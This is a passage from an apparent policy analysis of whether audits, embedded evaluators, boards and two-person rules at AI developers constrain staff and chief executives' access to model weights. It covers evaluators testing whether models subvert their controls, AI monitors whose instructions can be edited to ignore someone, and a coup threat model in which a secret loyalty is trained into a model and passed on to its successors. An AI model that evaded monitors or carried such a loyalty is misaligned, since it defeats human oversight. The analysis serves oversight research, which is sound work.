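Anthropic lists four certificates or similar attestations in the May 2025 report: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2. ISO 27001 concerns the management of information security, ISO 42001 the management of AI, and CSA STAR the security of cloud services. Anthropic doesn't say in the report which of its systems each one covers.

The company defines the scope of its audit. For a SOC 2 report, it describes a "system", and an accountant tests the controls on that system. An ISO 27001 certificate also applies to a stated scope. Suppose a developer describes its system as the servers that answer customers and the databases that store their conversations. The auditor finds those well protected and issues a clean report. If the developer's next model is on a separate research cluster that customers don't use, an employee could copy the weights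 from that cluster without breaking any control the auditor tested.

OpenAI's statements suggest a gap between outside checks on its products and on its research environment. It advertised SOC 2 compliance when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023. Ten months later it wrote that it was still "exploring compliance regimes" for its research environment, and called the protection of weights a "bespoke security problem" that would require some customised standards. As far as outsiders can tell, it hasn't published a certificate for that environment since.

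Auditors also test samples. Suppose that one in every 50 grants of access skipped the second approval, and that an auditor checked 25 grants at random. The chance of missing every improper one would be

0.98²⁵ ≈ 60%.

With 200 grants, the chance would fall to about 2%. A company that logs every grant could search all of them instead of relying on a sample. Customers usually see the full SOC 2 report only under a confidentiality agreement, so the public may learn that a report exists but not how the auditor tested access.

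### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews are the best evidence so far that an outsider can see private material and still disagree with a developer in public. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and received a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one.

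The third review, published in May 2026, was the most critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies provide access to models and free use of them.

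All three reviews concern dangers from the models. The section of the February report that METR examined in May did not include the appendix on model weight security.

Anthropic's policy describes a fuller review that would include it. At least one outside reviewer would receive each section of a Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions, and would have 30 days to comment in public. The policy requires this only when a report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. Even in the fuller review, the reviewer only gets the text and can ask questions. The policy doesn't provide an account for testing whether the approval rule can be bypassed.

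### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 both companies pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving METR staff "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six people had received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

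Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Groups in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only group in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

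This arrangement could produce a finding on insider access. METR may assess Anthropic's "safety practices", and the protected categories Anthropic has named (customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture) don't include the number of employees who can open the weights. But METR's stated interest is in risks from the models, and neither organisation has announced that it will check the two-party rule.

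Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks. METR has less power than those examiners, because it is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't send its examiners away. But METR has more freedom to publish, because bank examiners in the United States keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, which it lists in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None has staff access to weights as its subject:

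- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone could detect it.
- METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitors.
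- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, looks for problems during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. He also quoted a condition that would hamper any check on insiders. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Outsiders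 tend to first hear about exceptions to an approval rule from employees, and may find them hard to establish any other way.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account. Either way, a company can't easily punish leaks to evaluators without also discouraging employees from warning them about problems.

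The evaluators also count as insiders because they have authorised access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals, and discussed having staff watch them work and barring them from serving two developers at once. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

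The evaluators' work is harder than an audit of access would be. Researchers told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often can't predict how a model will behave in other settings, and Anka Reuel of Stanford called the evaluation of complex systems "a mess". Security auditors routinely check who can open a file and whether a second person approved it each time.

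### Checks by governments

Official checks are further off. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, California plans a register of auditors, and the European Commission asked about security practices in August 2026. A register can list qualified auditors, but that doesn't mean any company gets audited. If the Illinois auditors measure a developer against its own published framework, they will examine insider access only to the extent that the framework covers it. The Commission has the clearest reason to ask about insiders because the EU code covers them, but the answers it receives don't automatically become public.

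ITPro reported in November that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". The suit concerns AI agents, but it could bring internal security records into evidence, which may allow a court to check some of OpenAI's claims about insider access.

| Check | Staff access to weights in scope? | Public results? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's penetration test, reported June 2024 | Possibly; the starting point is unknown | None |
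| Audits of Anthropic's ASL-3 design, reported May 2025 | Probably the approval rule, but not theft by people with access | Only that the auditors suggested improvements |
| SOC 2 and ISO audits | Only if the company included its research systems | Existence of the certificate; usually not the full report |
| Anthropic's annual procedural review | Not directly | No promise to publish |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, 2025–26 | Not as a subject of their own | Yes |
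| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Permitted, but not announced | Promised, with limited redactions |
| Four groups inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | No | Promised, with redactions and limits on staff interviews |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Unclear | Unclear |
| California's register of auditors | Not a check in itself | Unclear |
| European Commission's questions, August 2026 | Plausibly, through the EU code | Unclear |

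### Which details would help a thief?

OpenAI's detection methods and Anthropic's bandwidth limits are worth keeping secret, since a thief who knew them could evade them. There is much less reason to hide facts that insiders already know, such as whether a colleague has to approve a request for the weights. Publishing that rule would mainly show an outside thief that one stolen account won't be enough.

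Whether to disclose the number of people with access is harder to decide. If a foreign intelligence service learned that 12 people could open the weights, it would know it had few targets, though job titles and research papers already help it identify them. Broad ranges, like those suggested earlier for the survey, would reveal less.

The rate of exceptions is the most revealing number. In the earlier example of 50 people, each with a 0.1% chance of being malicious, a second approver for everyone cut the chance of a possible theft to about 0.12%. Now suppose that five of the 50 have an exception and can act alone. The chance of a possible theft rises to

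1 − 0.999⁵ × (1 − 0.00096) ≈ 0.6%,

where 0.00096 is the chance of two malicious people among the other 45. Five exceptions make the whole group about five times as dangerous. Publishing the rate would tell a thief that a gap exists but not where to find it. A company with many exceptions does have a reason to keep quiet, but it's also the company whose two-person rule outsiders would be most wrong to trust. It could publish last year's rate after closing the gaps.

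ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's address system, offers a precedent for this kind of openness. It holds a master key that lets computers check that address records are genuine. At each of two sites, at least three of seven named volunteers from outside the organisation must take part before anyone can use the key, which is stricter than a two-person rule. ICANN publishes the volunteers' names, streams the ceremonies where the key is used, and posts the scripts with any departures from procedure marked. In February 2020, it announced that it had to postpone a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open.

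ICANN normally uses the key about four times a year, while researchers need model weights every day, so no AI developer could adopt the same procedure for routine work. ICANN also depends on public trust in a way that a company with trade secrets does not. But its openness hasn't made the key easy to steal, because no volunteer can use it alone. ICANN commissions an outside audit of the system that protects the key and publishes a short version, known as a SOC 3 report. An AI developer that already pays for SOC 2 audits could ask its auditor for a SOC 3 report on the storage that holds its weights, and publish it.

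## Do the published controls bind founders, chief executives and senior leaders?

An approval rule protects model weights only if the approver can refuse, and few employees find it easy to refuse the person who runs the company. Anthropic wrote the only published text found so far that includes a chief executive among the people whom controls should restrict. The text is a recommendation to the whole AI industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own.

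Four questions help establish whether a control binds a company's senior leaders. Does it cover them? Can they approve, waive or change it? Who do the people operating it report to? Who outside management learns of a breach or an exemption?

### The sentence on the chief executive

Versions 3 and 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommend restricting employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as the most privileged technical staff. The recommendation applies once models can automate AI research. Version 3.4 defines this as models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

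The sentence is about using models, and a separate recommendation covers theft of weights. The sentence calls for an internal usage policy, meaning rules on what staff may do with the company's models, and for "compartmentalization, controls and/or monitoring" to restrict anyone's ability to get around those rules. Because of the "and/or", a company could meet the recommendation by logging what its chief executive asks a model without blocking anything, which would work only if someone able to act against the chief executive read the log. Anthropic also wrote that a strong safety argument "will likely require" these measures, so a developer could argue that some other measure would be enough.

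Anthropic's own plan for the same models is the "eyes on everything" AI search of its records. The plan doesn't exempt leaders, and complete records would include a chief executive's sessions. But Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who receives the alerts or who can change the AI's instructions. If the chief executive controls both, the search doesn't constrain him in practice.

In an appendix, Anthropic promises more in two situations. If it has a model at this level and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument along the lines of its industry recommendations. The sentence on the chief executive would then come close to binding Anthropic, until the company decided it no longer had a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed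 their overall protections. Mowshowitz pointed out that the appendix leaves out the case he considers most likely, in which no company is clearly ahead and a strong competitor has weaker safeguards.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision afterwards. Yoav Tzfati, cited by Mowshowitz, noted that the two officers may decide whatever they want regardless of what the reports contain, unless another body has a veto.

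The Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if Anthropic's reason for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, so the chief executive can't rewrite it alone. Neither power covers day-to-day access, so letting one more executive use an internal model would not need the board's approval under this policy.

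The Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest thing Anthropic has to a second approver for its chief executive. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, to replace Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee, which makes a refusal more credible. But Kaplan is also a long-standing colleague of the chief executive with a similar stake in the company's success, so he is less independent than the approver assumed in the earlier calculations.

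Staff can report suspected breaches of Anthropic's policy anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member, but the policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. A complaint that the chief executive had bypassed a control should therefore reach the directors within about three months, if the executive who received it passed it on. Anthropic "may" also tell the public.

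This structure also includes the Executive Risk Council that Anthropic planned in 2024. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in 2025 that the company had confirmed setting it up. Such a council can make other departments cooperate with the security team, but it is a poor place to send an alert about an executive.

### Founders, trustees and the vote

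Anthropic went public on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to prepare for the listing, brought more attention to who could overrule its leaders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced parts of that structure to those two founders and to the New York Times.

The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to replace directors, and the new board would then have to vote him out. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through Founder LLC, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that their majority also applies to electing the remaining directors.

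Any four of the seven founders can direct that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, so Dario Amodei's colleagues could outvote him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

However, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get special shares that vote on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If his reading is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees want it to. He also considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

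Anthropic also uses an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder. According to KSL, this allows Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, to sit on the committee for board nominations and corporate governance. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that she also chairs the board. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two people from outside management, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

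These are all powers over directors. The trustees could eventually change who runs Anthropic, but they could not intervene during the hours or days an access grant might last. To do that, the committee would need to see the access records itself.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer sits on its Safety and Security Committee. He was a member when the company created it in May 2024 but left that September, when it became an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. It can order safety measures, including halting a model's release.

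Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates approves or rejects the recommendation and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this division of powers may have changed.

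That framework governs dangerous capabilities, while requests for weights in research storage go through AccessManager. In describing the service, OpenAI doesn't say who may change the list of approvers. If a chief executive could have someone add a more willing approver, he wouldn't need to bypass the software to get access.

The head of Google DeepMind answers to Alphabet's management, so an executive outside the AI unit could refuse him. But the Frontier Safety Framework now leaves decisions to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". The earlier version named specific councils, but they were internal too. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes.

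Mark Zuckerberg has more power at Meta than any one person has at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. He is chief executive and board chair and holds roughly 60% of the votes. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. He therefore has final control over what counts as "commercially practicable" security for critical models under Meta's framework.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes. xAI promised in 2025 that employees could not change Grok's prompt without review, but whoever enforces that promise works for Musk. He controls the parent company as well, so an xAI employee who appealed over his head would find nobody there.

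The table applies the four questions to each company. "Not established" means no answer was found. An answer may exist in the company's internal rules or in a document that has not been checked, so the label is not evidence that leaders are exempt.

| Developer | Are executives covered? | Can they approve, waive or change the control? | To whom do its operators report? | Who outside management learns of a breach or exemption? |
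|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named in the industry recommendation; its own plan covers "insiders", undefined | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board approves policy changes | An executive council oversees security; the officer's own superior is not established | The board, quarterly, for reported breaches of the policy |
| OpenAI | It screens employees and contractors; leaders not established | Chief executive or delegate decides under the 2025 framework; the board can reverse | Not established | The board's safety committee can ask for information |
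| Google | Not established | An unnamed "governance function" decides | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Not established | Not established; Zuckerberg controls the vote | Not established | "Relevant authorities", for summaries of internal-use risk |
| xAI | Its Security Goal names insiders; Musk's position is not established | Not established; Musk controls the parent company | Not established | Not established |

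The EU code adds to the last column for all of them except Meta, which didn't sign it. Signatories agree to tell the EU's AI Office about serious cybersecurity breaches. A chief executive would most likely get access through an exemption, which isn't a breach if the person who granted it had the authority to do so. Reports would go to a board committee under the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord has no rule on staff access for the committee to enforce.

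### Why a second approver may not stop a leader

The two-person rule protects against theft because a thief would need an accomplice. The rule is harder to enforce against a chief executive, who can choose a friendly approver, move a stubborn one to another job, declare an emergency, or have someone change the rule.

Suppose that ten people may approve requests for the weights, and that each would refuse an improper request from the chief executive nine times out of ten. If he can ask them one after another, the chance that at least one agrees is

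1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Requiring two approvals lowers the chance of approval to about 26%. If software picks one approver at random and a refusal is final, the chance falls to 10%, even though only one approval is needed. An ordinary employee who asked one colleague after another would soon attract attention, but a chief executive can do so in the normal course of business. Sending every refusal straight to a board committee would make asking around riskier for a chief executive too.

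Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, a research non-profit, set out the gravest version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument starts from the observation that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and that those people can refuse. Advanced AI could do the same work without refusing. The paper describes three ways in which this could let a small group take over a country:

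- Leaders replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them and not to the institution or the law.
- Someone with access to training builds a secret loyalty into a model, which then helps to train its successors and could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people have exclusive use of abilities such as cyberattack, weapons design and strategic planning, far beyond what anyone else has.

Approval rules for weights might stop someone from giving a model a secret loyalty, if the rules cover changes to the weights as well as copying. They don't prevent exclusive use, because a leader can have his company run a model for him without copying its weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend technically enforced rules on internal use, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to the strongest capabilities so that no group has them alone.

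The first of the three routes also weakens the controls themselves. If AI reads the logs, as Anthropic plans, or monitors other AI agents, as it does at OpenAI, it replaces employees who might have resigned in protest or complained to a journalist or a regulator. An AI monitor could be more reliable than an employee who fears losing their salary, but anyone who can edit its instructions can make it ignore one person. Protecting those instructions from the chief executive therefore matters as much as protecting the weights.

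The paper's argument about coups is based on history and on abilities that AI may acquire. It doesn't depend on any current leader intending to stage one, and no leader of an AI developer is known to have attempted one.

### What stands in a leader's way

Chief executives rarely have a working reason to open model weights, so under least privilege they should not have permission to do so. A chief executive would need an engineer to fetch a copy, and that engineer could refuse or report the request. This argument is strong for a company whose leader is mainly a manager, but weaker for Anthropic, where Financial Express lists co-founders as chief compute officer, chief science officer, chief architect and head of interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Their jobs could easily require close access to models, and any four founders can direct the controlling vote.

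Leaders would also need other people's help to move a frontier model's weights out of a company secretly. It would take storage, network changes and cooperation from a cloud provider or data-centre team, and anyone involved could disclose it. This need for help is probably the strongest protection against theft today. Using a model inside the company takes far less help, perhaps only an account and a large amount of computing power, which AI companies allocate routinely.

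A chief executive who sold the weights for personal gain would face the same trade-secret laws as Linwei Ding. The law is less clear for a leader who acts in the company's name. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework against "unauthorized" transfer of unreleased weights by internal parties, but a chief executive may be the person who authorises transfers. A published rule that nobody can authorise their own access would settle that question, because large developers have to comply with their own frameworks.

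SB 53 requires the internal channel for complaints to give officers and directors a summary at least once a quarter, but waives this duty for any officer or director whom the complaint accuses. Its protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so they might not cover an engineer on another team who noticed the chief executive's name in an access log. Reports that reach leaders can also fail, as when OpenAI executives put the release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring.

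### A test: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board's legal position was about as strong as a board's can be, because a non-profit controlled the company, no shareholder could outvote the directors, and four of the six directors were enough to act.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, with immediate effect. Two days later, he posted a photograph of himself at the office wearing a visitor's badge. The board had evidently removed his usual access to the office, which a control on executives should be able to do. It isn't publicly known what happened to his computer accounts.

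The board's control lasted five days. A leader needs employees' help, and OpenAI's employees used that power to restore Altman. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and OpenAI brought him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Employees' reasons for signing included loyalty, a share sale that the crisis had put at risk, and how little the board had explained.

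This weakens the argument that leaders are restrained because they depend on others. Dependence restrains a leader only if the others disagree with him, and at a young company many of them will owe him their jobs and much of their wealth. An approver who wanted to refuse the chief executive would have to consider whether colleagues would support the refusal. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem with the company's staff, who numbered about 5,300 by September 2026 according to Mowshowitz, if they replaced directors to remove a popular founder.

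The crisis also bears on whether a board would learn of an exemption. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well they worked. Bret Taylor, who became chair, disagreed with her about why the board acted. He said an outside law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety or security did not cause the dismissal. The review concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. If Toner's account is accurate, the board had to rely on management to learn whether management was following the rules.

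The test was limited because nobody accused Altman of taking weights or getting around an access control, and OpenAI had not yet published its approval rule. It tested a board's general power over a chief executive, at a company with unusually loyal staff. It still suggests that the power to dismiss is a weak safeguard for access, because directors can use it only rarely and with serious consequences. A standing rule that excludes the chief executive from certain systems would require much less of directors.

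### When only insiders can use the model

Leaders' access would matter more if developers stopped releasing their best models. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some were questioning whether to train new ones at all.

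Some of Mills's sources see keeping the strongest models inside the companies as a solution. This would keep dangerous abilities away from the public, but it is also the exclusive use that Davidson and colleagues warn about. These models' abilities are already valuable. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

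Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety. These opinions are anonymous, but they come from the people who would have to refuse an improper request. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

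Many of the checks on leaders apply only when a company releases a model. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others. To check leaders when a model stays inside the company, the board would need a say over who may use it and for what.

Anthropic's policy does cover some unreleased models. If the company determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders could then learn that the model exists and how dangerous Anthropic thinks it is. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and the company doesn't have to disclose in the analysis who can use the model or whether its chief executive can.
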